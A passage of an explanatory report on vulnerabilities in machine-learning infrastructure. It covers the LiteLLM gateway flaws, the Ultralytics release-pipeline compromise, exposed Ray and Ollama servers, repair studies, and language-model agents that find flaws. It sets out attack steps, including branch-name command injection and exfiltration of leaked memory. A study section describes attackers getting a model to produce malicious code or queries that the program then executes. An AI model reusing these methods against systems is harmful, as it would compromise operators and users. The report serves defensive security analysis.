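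A flaw can also spread from a program to its add-ons, which is less expected than the reverse. LMCache is an add-on for vLLM, yet Chainguard, a company that builds and maintains software packages, lists a vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-73558, in an advisory for one of its LMCache packages. The likely reason is that the package includes vLLM code. An operator who thinks of the package only as a cache might ignore a security notice about vLLM.

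Some flaws appear only when two projects are used together. In vLLM before version 0.30.0, one malformed value in a request could crash the server, but only if the server was connected to LMCache's multiprocess mode (CVE-2026-105756). Testing vLLM without LMCache would not have triggered the crash.

### When a dependency removes the login

A flaw in a dependency can also make an existing flaw much worse. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that gives a company's applications one connection to many language models and stores the keys for all of them. It has a feature for testing a connection to an outside tool before saving it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that two parts of this feature accepted a command from the user and ran it on the gateway's machine.

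Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that a flaw in LiteLLM and another in Starlette, a small library LiteLLM relies on to handle web requests, together let a stranger run commands without a key. The LiteLLM flaw at first seemed to require a valid key, though even one with few permissions would do, so only employees and people who had stolen a key could have used it. The Starlette flaw (CVE-2026-48710) removed that requirement by letting attackers bypass authentication.

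Each severity score covers only one flaw, so an operator could not have learned this from either record alone. LiteLLM version 1.83.7 restricted the test feature to administrators and moved to a newer Starlette. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw. Nobody had confirmed that they were also using the Starlette flaw, so these attacks may have relied on stolen keys.

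Many companies may run LiteLLM without having chosen it. Check Point Research, which found two later flaws in LiteLLM, advises security teams to look for copies of it inside other AI platforms and internal tools, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. A company that bought such a platform has no reason to follow LiteLLM's security notices. It depends on the platform's maker to notice the flaw, install the repaired version, test it and send out an update.

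### How Ultralytics published a miner

Copied code and dependencies spread mistakes. In an attack on the release process, someone adds malicious code, and the project's own distribution system delivers it to users.

Ultralytics makes the most widely used software for YOLO models. In December 2024 an attacker got malicious versions of its Python package onto PyPI, the Python Package Index, where most Python packages are published. The attack worked like this:

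1. Ultralytics, like many projects, used GitHub's automated jobs to handle proposed changes. One of these jobs ran with the project's own permissions, even when the proposal came from a stranger.
2. The job inserted the name of the proposal's branch (a named line of changes) into an operating system command. This is the same mistake as pasting an untrusted file name into a command.
3. The attacker submitted a proposal whose branch name contained a command, and the job ran it. No maintainer had to accept the proposal.
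4. The attacker used this access to tamper with a cache of files that the project's release job also used.
5. When the project next made a release, the job built the package with the attacker's additions and published it as usual. This produced versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.
6. The malicious versions downloaded a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine.

The malicious code existed only in the finished package, so a careful reviewer would have found nothing in the public source code. The package really did come from Ultralytics, so checking its origin wouldn't have helped either.

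Ultralytics removed the two versions, repaired the release job the attacker had first used, and released a clean version. Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, apparently with a stolen PyPI password token that still worked after the repair.

The attacker could have done more damage with the same access. A cryptocurrency miner wastes electricity and computing time, and people notice when it slows a machine down. The attacker could instead have quietly copied training data or cloud passwords, and many machines that run YOLO have both.

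LiteLLM had a similar compromise in March 2026. According to Help Net Security, a group called TeamPCP attacked its developer's supply chain, which led to malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it is a gateway that holds keys for many model providers, and anyone with those keys can run up bills in the owner's name. TechRadar puts its downloads at more than 90 million a month, or about 125,000 an hour. Only some of those would fetch the newest version, since many companies pin the version they install, and many downloads are repeats by automated systems. Still, a malicious version can reach many machines even if it is online only briefly.

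Updating quickly is the right response to a CVE, but it infects the user when the new release is itself compromised. A company that waited a few days before installing each new Ultralytics release would have avoided the cryptocurrency miner, but it would have stayed exposed during those days to any flaw the release fixed.

### Who counts as inside the network?

Most of the servers in this section that don't require a login were designed for a private network, where the servers' owner also owns and controls every machine that can send them a message. vLLM's advisory *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) states this assumption. It says the connection used by a feature for moving caches between machines, which received pickles through ZeroMQ in versions 0.6.5 to 0.7.x, was open to the network "by design".

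There are reasonable arguments for such a design. A login adds little protection as long as a firewall keeps outsiders out. It also requires someone to create keys, deliver them to each machine and replace them when they leak, and a mistake can stop the whole service. Developers of inference servers also compete on speed, and Oligo says this is the main reason they readily borrow each other's components.

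The need for performance explains why projects copied the code better than it explains why the code used pickle. Pickle mostly saves programmers time, because they can send any Python object without first describing its structure. Meta and Modular both replaced it after Oligo's reports, and Modular did so quickly. If pickle had been essential to performance, they would probably have chosen a repair like NVIDIA's.

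Many projects also warn their users or choose a cautious default. For example, LMCache's cache server accepted connections only from its own machine unless the operator changed a setting. This default kept most single-machine installations safe from the flaw. But a main purpose of the multiprocess mode was to share a cache among several machines, which requires opening the port to them. According to The Hacker News, LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, started the server listening on every network interface. An operator who followed that example would have been exposed.

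The assumption is even weaker in a shared cluster. By default, Kubernetes lets any program in a cluster connect to any other, even one belonging to another team. Suppose the company behind the leaf app runs its cache server in the same cluster as a data scientist's experiments and a public website. If the data scientist loads a malicious model, the attacker's code starts on a machine that can connect to the cache server, and can take over the server with a single message. That message doesn't pass through a firewall around the cluster. JFrog's interim advice on LMCache was to keep the port on the local machine or on a trusted cluster network. Restricting access reduces the number of machines that can attack, but any machine that can still connect can run code on the server.

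An attacker may not need to run code inside the network. Some services fetch an address that the user supplies and return the result, so an outsider can use them to relay requests to machines that only the service can reach. One of the four LMCache CVEs from 7 October was for a flaw of this kind in its monitoring service.

Many servers that were meant to be private are on the open internet. Oligo found thousands of exposed ZeroMQ sockets, though it identified only some as inference servers, and not every program that uses ZeroMQ also uses pickle. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6%, or close to 300, accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds also had a flaw that let one part of the program accept any made-up key (CVE-2026-59822), so even an owner who had set a proper key could be exposed.

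The largest example is Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) explains that Ollama's designers intended it for local use and gave it no login, but people often open it to a network so that several users or containers can share it. About 300,000 copies may be reachable from the internet.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in how Ollama read GGUF files (CVE-2026-7482). A file could declare a tensor larger than the data it contained. When Ollama converted such a file into a new model, it read past the end of the buffer and copied whatever it found there into the model. This could include passwords or other users' conversations. An attacker could then steal the data remotely by telling Ollama to upload the model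 to a server of the attacker's choice. Ollama is written in a language that normally prevents such reads, but the protection was switched off in this part of the code.

A stranger could carry out every step on an open server, because uploading a file, creating a model and sending it elsewhere are ordinary features that Ollama offers to anyone who can connect. If Ollama were running on a laptop that accepted no outside connections, the owner would have had to load the bad file personally.

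## Why are reported flaws slow to be fixed, and fixed versions slow to be used?

A reported flaw stays dangerous until its maintainers accept that it is a flaw, someone writes a working fix, and the people running the software install it. Maintainers sometimes reject a report because the program works as designed. Fixes are usually short, but it is hard to tell whether they are complete. Installing them can take years, because machine-learning packages depend on particular versions of each other and a company may have nobody responsible for upgrading them.

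### What maintainers promise to defend

Many projects publish a security policy that explains what the maintainers will treat as a vulnerability. In 2025, the policies of TensorFlow and PyTorch both started from the idea that a model is a program. Under TensorFlow's policy, for example, a matrix multiplication that lets an attacker run code is a vulnerability, but a file-writing operation that writes a file is not. A hostile model that overwrites a user's documents may therefore involve no vulnerability in TensorFlow.

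PyTorch's maintainers also advise people to isolate untrusted models, but their documentation recommends `weights_only` as a protection, so they treated both known ways around it as vulnerabilities and fixed them. If a user turns the setting off and a file runs a command, PyTorch is working as documented.

The two policies are nearly the same on networks. The features that let training machines exchange messages are for internal use only, and they don't check who is connecting. The documentation for the vLLM inference server gives similar advice about machines that share the work of running one model. But vLLM's maintainers don't dismiss every report on these grounds. They published the Mooncake flaw, described earlier, as a vulnerability, although they had left the connection open on purpose.

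A narrow policy makes sense because TensorFlow's developers would have to remove features that people use if they had to treat every powerful operation as a flaw. But such a policy protects only users who have read it and can follow it.

### Ray and the missing login

The best-known dispute over such a policy concerns Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs, including model training, across a group of machines. The company Anyscale maintains it. Ray runs programs that users submit through an interface called the Jobs API. The API didn't require users to authenticate, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the machines.

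Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered this flaw in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Its CVSS score is 9.8 because, according to the rating in OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an attacker can reach the interface over a network without an account or a user's help, and can seriously harm data and service.

The missing login was one of five Ray flaws with CVEs. Anyscale fixed the other four in version 2.8.1 but disputed this one. According to Plushcap's *Anyscale update on Ray CVEs*, the company considered the missing login a design decision, not a bug, because Ray's security boundary is outside the cluster and whoever runs the cluster has to keep strangers out. Anyscale did accept that a login would be useful as a second layer of defence and planned to add one as a new feature.

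This position has some merit. Ray exists to run the programs that people send it, and its documentation said that it needed a strictly controlled network. The score of 9.8 is based on an attacker being able to reach the interface, which the documentation told operators to prevent. TensorFlow and PyTorch also make operators responsible for restricting access to their networking features.

But many operators of Ray didn't follow the documentation, and attackers took advantage. TechTarget reported in March 2024 that, according to Oligo Security, attackers were widely exploiting the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, which let them reach sensitive data and hijack computing power. Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the CVE record appeared. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes attackers using compromised clusters to build a self-spreading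 botnet, a network of hijacked machines. It also reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, a count of those attackers might reach, whether or not they have taken them over.

The dispute also made the flaw harder for operators to find. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-48022* lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as vulnerable, so a scanner that compares installed versions with that list will report nothing for version 2.9 or 2.40. But *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, mentions token authentication only from version 2.52.0. (A token is a secret that a program sends with each request to prove it has permission.) A company could therefore upgrade, get a clean scan and still have a cluster that accepted programs from anyone who could connect.

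Ray 2.52.0 improved security less than it could have, because its login is off unless the operator turns it on. The security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE for this default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew it in December 2025, after the CVE programme's dispute process decided that it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The new CVE also conflicted with the original one, which the databases still marked as disputed in 2026.

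Anyscale's reasoning is consistent, but it mostly settles who is responsible for a break-in and does little to prevent one. An operator who doesn't know that the boundary exists won't build a firewall along it, and probably won't turn on an optional login either. Turning the login on by default would protect that operator but break scripts that submit jobs without a token. After two years of attacks, that tradeoff seems worthwhile. The decision on the 2025 CVE also shows that if maintainers declare a default to be intended, there may be no CVE for it and no fixed version for a scanner to recommend.

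### Short repairs that are hard to check

When maintainers do accept a report, the repair is usually small. In the early version of the study by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, 73.9% of repairs fell into the two smallest size groups, though this figure is approximate because the groups overlap as defined. The size of a repair had little to do with the cause of the flaw. Similarly, Lai and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of repairs changed 1,000 lines or more.

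The most common repair in the final version of the study by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues was adding a check. Of the 155 added checks, 78 inspect a tensor's shape or other properties, 39 catch overflows and 38 catch null pointers. Developers often add a check even when they could change the number's type instead. For example, TensorFlow's code for joining tensors stored a dimension in a 32-bit integer, and the developer kept that type but made the program stop with an error if the dimension didn't fit.

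A missing check takes a few lines to add, but the developer has to find every place that needs it and show that it doesn't reject valid inputs. Lai and colleagues found that repairs seldom included a way to reproduce the flaw. Many descriptions gave only the symptom, such as a crash, and not the cause or how the change removed it, so a reviewer has to work out the cause again before judging the repair. The OpenCV crash described earlier needed two repairs.

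Existing tests are a weak safeguard. For their early version, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues built DeepMut, which deliberately damages a library to see whether its tests notice. It worked like this:

1. DeepMut searched TensorFlow's kernels for checks like those that developers had added to repair earlier flaws.
2. It removed or altered one check.
3. It compiled TensorFlow again and ran the tests.
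4. It recorded whether any test failed, then moved on to the next check.

DeepMut made more than 3,000 such changes, and the tests missed about 1,200 of them. In one example, it deleted the lines that check whether a tensor can be expanded to a requested shape, and every kernel test still passed. TensorFlow's security team confirmed that the tests didn't cover these cases. The experiment used version 2.7, so the team may have filled the gaps since, and some of the deleted checks may have been redundant. Even so, a test suite that can't detect a missing check won't catch a repair that leaves one out, or a later cleanup of the code that removes it.

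### Can language models write the repairs?

Short repairs that follow a familiar pattern seem suited to a repair agent, a program in which a language model reads the code, edits it and usually runs tests over several steps. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on software built around large language models.

One study started with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws, and found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities recorded for them in three public databases. Five security researchers labelled each vulnerability independently, then discussed their disagreements. They set aside 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were ordinary flaws in software that uses a language model, such as one that lets a request read files outside the permitted folder.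 An attacker can exploit these flaws without involving the model.

In the other 41, the attack depends on the model's output. In Langroid, a library for building such software, an attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression, which the program then evaluated as code (CVE-2025-46725). Twenty of the 41 involved generated code or expressions. In the rest, the model wrote a database query, selected an action, or produced text that a web page or another part of the program handled unsafely.

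For each flaw, the researchers wrote a description that didn't hint at the solution, several versions of the attack, and tests of the program's normal functions. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, every attack failed and every normal function worked. The researchers used fixed malicious text in place of a live model's output so that variation in the output wouldn't affect the results.

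They combined five repair tools with four language models. The table gives each tool's average success rate over the four models, calculated from their results.

| Repair tool | Ordinary flaws repaired | Flaws involving a model's output or actions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 46.3% | 32.9% |
| SWE-agent | 43.3% | 34.1% |
| Aider | 35.7% | 18.9% |
| AutoCodeRover (Python flaws only) | 31.0% | 23.6% |
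| Agentless (Python flaws only) | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| Average of all 20 combinations | 36.6% | 25.8% |

Repair rates varied widely between language models. On the flaws that involve a model, the five tools repaired an average of 9.9% with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 36.2% with the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of these 41 flaws. On the ordinary flaws, OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, repairing 45 of 75. Results for any one model will soon be out of date, so the ways the repairs failed are more informative than the averages.

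The tools made 571 unsuccessful attempts to fix the 41 flaws that involve a model, and 469 of those attempts produced a patch. In 219 cases, the patched program worked normally but at least one version of the attack still succeeded. In another 120, the patch stopped the attacks but broke a normal function. These two groups make up 72.3% of the failed patches.

The 219 are more worrying because a maintainer who ran only tests of normal functions would see every test pass and might publish the patch as a fix. Ma and colleagues caught these failures because they had written several versions of each attack beforehand. The DeepMut experiment suggests that a real project may not have such tests.

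One failed repair was for a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data. The model could write a database command, ATTACH, that created files on the machine (CVE-2024-12911). The agent's repair blocked queries containing dangerous words, including harmless queries in which "attach" was only part of a name. The developers had instead configured the database to block the action.

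In ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with models, the model's text could contain web code that ran in a user's browser (CVE-2024-3402). The agent cleaned the text at one point in the program, but messages in a certain format skipped that point. The developers had instead cleaned all text just before displaying it. As with the loading settings for model files, the repair that worked was made where the dangerous action happens.

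Agents did better when the dangerous action was easy to see. The best combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, where the problem is often a single call to a function such as `eval`. Fifteen of the 20 combinations repaired none of the flaws involving unsafe display of a model's text, though there were only four.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a flaw is harder to repair when it involves the model. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. When they adjusted for one other factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, the odds of a successful repair were about 40% lower for flaws involving the model. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were about 22% lower, and they give no margin of error for that figure. Correct repairs of these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared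 with 14 for other flaws.

The average successful repair cost between five cents and about ten dollars, depending on the tool and model, so cost is not the main obstacle. These figures exclude the time a maintainer spends deciding which patches are successful. The study also provides little evidence about memory errors in operator kernels, because its ordinary flaws were mostly kinds found in web software, such as access to the wrong files.

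### Why teams keep old versions

Once a repaired version exists, every user has to install it. Many teams pin their packages, meaning they list an exact version of each and install only that version. Pinning makes an installation repeatable, but it also keeps a known flaw in place until someone changes the list.

On a machine with GPUs, changing one line of the list can mean changing several others. Each vLLM release is built for a particular PyTorch release, each PyTorch release is built for certain versions of NVIDIA's GPU libraries, and those libraries require a recent enough driver. If the company behind the leaf app needs a new vLLM version to remove a flaw, it may also need a newer PyTorch, newer GPU libraries and a newer driver. Installing the driver takes an administrator and usually a restart, and other teams may be running models on the same machine. Any of those teams that uses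 a kernel it compiled for the old PyTorch has to recompile it.

Saved models can also tie a team to an old version of a library. A pickle file refers to classes by name, so it may not load if a new release renames or moves a class. Scikit-learn doesn't support loading a pickled model with a different version from the one that saved it. To upgrade, the team has to convert the model or retrain it, and retraining may be impossible if the original data is gone.

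Some security releases change behaviour on purpose. PyTorch 2.6.0, for example, fixed the TorchScript flaw but also turned `weights_only` on by default. This setting rejects some legitimate files, so a team that upgraded for the fix could find that its own models no longer loaded. The quickest way to load them again is to turn the setting off, which removes the protection the team upgraded for.

Even if everything loads after an upgrade, the model's outputs may change slightly. A new kernel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results from one release to the next. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.9. A payment that scored 0.8999 before the upgrade might score 0.9001 after it and be blocked. Few payments are so close to the limit, but the bank may have to show its auditors that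 the model still behaves as it did when they approved it. A researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment has a similar reason to keep the old version.

Each upgrade therefore needs a new round of tests. If the bank runs six models on two kinds of GPU, it must check 12 combinations for accuracy, speed and memory use. Doing this every month for every library would take up much of a small team's time, so teams tend to postpone upgrades. This makes the next upgrade harder, because more has changed. However, pinning also keeps out compromised new releases, like those of Ultralytics.

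### What the Keras downloads show

Digregorio and colleagues used download counts to gauge how slowly people upgrade. Keras 3.9.0, which fixed the first safe-mode flaw to receive a CVE, was released on 5 March 2025. They counted PyPI downloads from that day until 26 March, the day before the next release. This was the most favorable period for 3.9.0, since it was the newest version throughout.

Version 3.9.0 had the most downloads. The next two were both released in 2023, version 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and version 2.13.1 with 900,000. No other 3.x version reached 500,000. So some users adopted the repaired version quickly, but many downloads were still of software about two years old.

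People probably used the two old Keras versions because TensorFlow required them. TensorFlow 2.15 and 2.13 each required the Keras version with the matching number, so installing either release also installed the old Keras. Many of these users may never have chosen a Keras version. To move to Keras 3, they would also have had to change their TensorFlow version and possibly their own code, because Keras 3 was a major rewrite.

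Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads can exceed the number of installations. A project that downloads Keras 50 times a day would do so 1,100 times in those 22 days, so 1,000 such projects could account for all the downloads of version 2.15.0. The counts also can't show whether anyone used the old versions to load models from strangers. Digregorio and colleagues offer the counts only as a hint, but the counts do support the modest conclusion that old versions were still in regular use.

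### Whose job is it?

Someone in the company has to read the security notice, decide whether it matters and arrange the upgrade. The people who know which models the upgrade would break are usually data scientists or machine-learning engineers on a different team from the people who follow security notices.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed model builders and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many expected the makers of platforms such as TensorFlow or PyTorch to have dealt with attacks already.

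Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*, a title that quotes one of them. They had trouble judging security risks, their employers gave them little reason to spend time on them, and the way companies divided up the work also discouraged them.

Both studies predate most of today's inference servers, and they were mainly about attacks on what a model has learned, such as doctored images, rather than flaws in libraries. The division of work they describe probably matters for library flaws too, because a data scientist who feels unqualified to judge an attack on a model is unlikely to feel qualified to judge a CVE in an image decoder.

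Of the 53 people in the newer survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or artificial intelligence and nine in security. This is weak evidence that most people who load models are not security specialists. The survey covered what respondents trusted, not who in their company was responsible, so it can't show whether the situation has improved since the interviews.

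Digregorio and colleagues also compared five model hubs, showing how responsibility for safety passes from one organisation to the next. Only Hugging Face documented that it scanned files. TensorFlow Hub relied on TensorFlow's SavedModel format for safety, although TensorFlow's developers had warned about it. Kaggle relied partly on running models in its isolated notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads the model. PyTorch Hub ran Python code straight from a repository and left users to judge whether it was safe.

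The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose a research team at the leaf app's company starts a Ray cluster for an experiment and assumes that the company firewall protects it. The researchers ask for access from home, so the network team opens a port, not knowing that Ray will run any program it receives. The security team's scanner compares the installed version with the disputed CVE and finds no match. A stranger can now run programs on the cluster, even though each team did its job.

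## Has vulnerability research by language models changed the balance?

Language-model agents can now find real flaws in large programs without human help, and the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Nobody knows how much of that increase the agents caused. The time it takes to repair or exploit a flaw has not clearly changed, but some maintainers now receive far more reports than they can handle. The evidence on machine-learning libraries comes from a few small studies.

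### How an agent looks for a flaw

Like a repair agent, an agent that searches for flaws works in several steps. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, built one called InfraScope, which takes a published flaw and looks for the same mistake in other projects. One search started from LlamaFactory, a program for adapting language models. Its users could enter the location of an adapter, a small file of extra weights, and LlamaFactory loaded that file with an unsafe call to `torch.load` (CVE-2025-53002). The search went roughly like this:

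1. Choose the code. A project can have hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for a model to consider at once. InfraScope divides the project into parts by function and starts with those that do the same job as the flawed part of LlamaFactory.
2. Form a hypothesis. The agent suspected that ms-swift, a similar program, also let a user's adapter reach `torch.load`.
3. Test the hypothesis. The agent traces the route through the code. If an attack looks possible, it writes a minimal one and runs it in an isolated container.
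4. Propose a repair. Some agents also write a patch, which is harder to check. In tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Any Example*, four models repaired an average of 37.9% of C and C++ flaws within three attempts, and up to 49.2% when they saw well-chosen examples of past repairs.

The flaw in ms-swift was real, and an ordinary static analyser could easily have missed it. The program put the user's text into an operating system command, which started a second process, and that process called `torch.load`. An analyser that follows function calls stops at the command, whereas a language model can read the command and work out what it starts.

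### What agents find that other tools miss

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on PyTorch itself in *Rise From The Ashes*. Their tool, Phoenix, analyses the code without running PyTorch. It starts from a past fix or a general type of weakness, finds related code, and describes how a tensor's shape, type and other properties pass from Python to C++ and GPU code. A language model then checks whether each layer is consistent with the assumptions made in the layer above.

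One bug Phoenix found in PyTorch was a missing pair of parentheses. When several processes share GPU memory, PyTorch reserves a block of it for signals and divides the block into channels. Each channel needs four bytes per process, so with eight processes, a block of 2,048 bytes has room for 2,048 / (4 × 8) = 64 channels. The code instead calculated 2,048 / 4 × 8 = 4,096, so it would have accepted channel numbers far beyond the end of the block. Phoenix found the bug by reading the code, whereas a fuzzer would need a suitable multi-GPU setup to trigger it.

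Another bug gave wrong answers without a crash. In a routine for three-dimensional data, PyTorch calculated where each example's values began in memory but left out the depth. If each example had a depth of 4, the routine looked for the second example a quarter of the way through the first. Phoenix didn't need the correct output to find the bug, because it could check the calculation against the memory layout that the rest of the code used.

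Phoenix raised 36 alarms, and Yang and colleagues judged 31 of them to be real bugs. Bandit, a security checker for Python, raised 172 alarms, of which one was a real bug, and Clang's static analyser raised 218, none of them real. PyTorch's maintainers had confirmed 26 of Phoenix's 31 bugs. Even if the other five were false alarms, Phoenix's false-alarm rate would be 28%, far lower than that of the older tools. Some of the 31 bugs concern error messages or slow code rather than security.

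Phoenix doesn't replace fuzzing. It found only one of the 20 bugs that two fuzzers using language models found in the same comparison. It also depends on retrieving the actual code. When Yang and colleagues removed the retrieval step, the model reasoned about code that did not exist, and the share of false alarms rose from 14% to 60%.

InfraScope reported 31 possible flaws across 20 projects, and the researchers judged 24 to be real. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same published flaws, found 25 real ones but also raised 39 false alarms. InfraScope missed 45 flaws that the other tools in the comparison found. It missed many of these in GPT-SoVITS, a speech program, because it stopped after three rounds of inspection. It found them after eight rounds, at about three times the cost.

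Most of InfraScope's seven false alarms came from misjudging who could attack. For example, it flagged a notebook in NVIDIA's IsaacSim for running the user's code, which is what notebooks are meant to do. The agent could prove that the code ran, but that didn't show that anyone had crossed a security boundary. An agent inspecting Ray would face the same problem with Ray's Jobs API, and a working demonstration would not settle the dispute with Anyscale.

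### What the public records show

*SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST and the universities of Grenoble and Maryland, is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of vulnerability research by language models. It rates what agents have done on real software, using more than 50,000 sources. It also compares common predictions about the agents' effects with a decade of public records, including 304,028 CVE records published since 2018.

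According to the first part, agents had found, proved and patched real flaws without human intervention by October 2025. The best agents also make few false reports. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners. This rate does not measure how many flaws an agent misses. Language models also did most of the reading and scoring for the review. In a first check, two of its authors agreed with the automatic rating of autonomy in 10 of 16 cases. They agreed in 15 of 16 after writing down their preferences and having everything rated again, which made the second check less independent.

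Organisations published more than twice as many CVE records from January to October 2026 (89,749) as in the same months of 2025 (39,638). The share with a severity of 7 or more on the CVSS scale rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. That accounts for about 4% of the increase in records. AI systems probably contributed more, because most records don't name any tool, but nobody can tell how much more. Six issuers, including GitHub, Oracle and the Linux kernel, produced two thirds of the increase, so changes in how a few organisations publish records could also have contributed. Such counts depend on record-keeping, as TensorFlow's burst of CVEs in 2021 showed.

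Repair times have barely changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. The initiative practises coordinated disclosure, reporting each flaw privately and giving the vendor 120 days to fix it before publishing. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on six weeks and 28 cases.

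This is limited evidence of stability because none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The sample can show whether vendors have become slower in general, but not how they handle AI-found flaws. It also includes only flaws that vendors fixed, so a vendor that takes 100 days to fix each of ten reported flaws and ignores 90 others has a median of 100 days. Chrome's bug tracker gives some direct evidence of how AI-found flaws are handled. In 2026, its developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, compared with 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system.

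Attacks have not come noticeably sooner either. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026. The security company Mandiant reports that its own measure fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, but that was before language models were finding flaws in real software.

### Which reports lead to a repair?

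Whether maintainers fix a flaw at all seems to depend on how the report reaches them. Lbath and colleagues collected figures from several programmes:

| Programme | Used language models | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects (within 90 days) | No | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, a Google research team (2019 to 2021) | No | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, a Google agent | Yes | 87 | 94% |
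| FuzzingBrain | Yes | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel (within 90 days) | No | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Yes | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | Yes | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Yes | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, through the bounty site HackerOne | Yes | 1,060 | 12% |

The last five programmes sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, who fixed 5% to 26% of them. The share was 58% to 94% for OSS-Fuzz and the three programmes that selected their reports carefully. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of sending can't explain the whole gap. Some recent reports may need more time. Maintainers also left most of syzbot's bulk reports unfixed before language models arrived.

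Although only a small percentage of their reports led to fixes, the four bulk programmes that used language models produced 1,265 fixes in total, compared with 118 from Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain. Another 7,000 of their reports have not led to a fix, assuming the programmes don't overlap. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, so someone has to review them to find the ones that matter.

### The work behind each report

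The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to its own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months led to 43 CVEs. The team says the other reports can take even longer to handle, because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit a bug than to confirm that somebody can.

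If each report takes four hours to assess, nine reports a month take 36 hours and 70 take 280, which is nearly the full-time work of two engineers. Four hours is a low assumption. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each report takes hours to days. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

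Stenberg also describes how the problem has changed. In 2025 only about 5% of curl's reports proved valid, and the project stopped paying for reports early in 2026 because so many were invented. By October the reports were mostly accurate and still arriving in large numbers. Many describe real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, and few include a fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says the general shift from bad reports to too many good ones happened in spring 2026.

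Bad reports are still a problem. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes this to a rise in invalid and irrelevant reports. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with every submission.

Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload because many people run the same tools on the same code. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, calling the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason. Duplicate discoveries also undermine coordinated disclosure, which works best if nobody else finds the flaw before it is made public. According to an older estimate, others rediscover only 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. In October 2026,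 three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Linux's developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

Others can sort AI findings before they reach a project's maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This saves the maintainers time, but GitHub and Microsoft had to do the work instead.

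### Do owners gain, or do findings outrun repairs?

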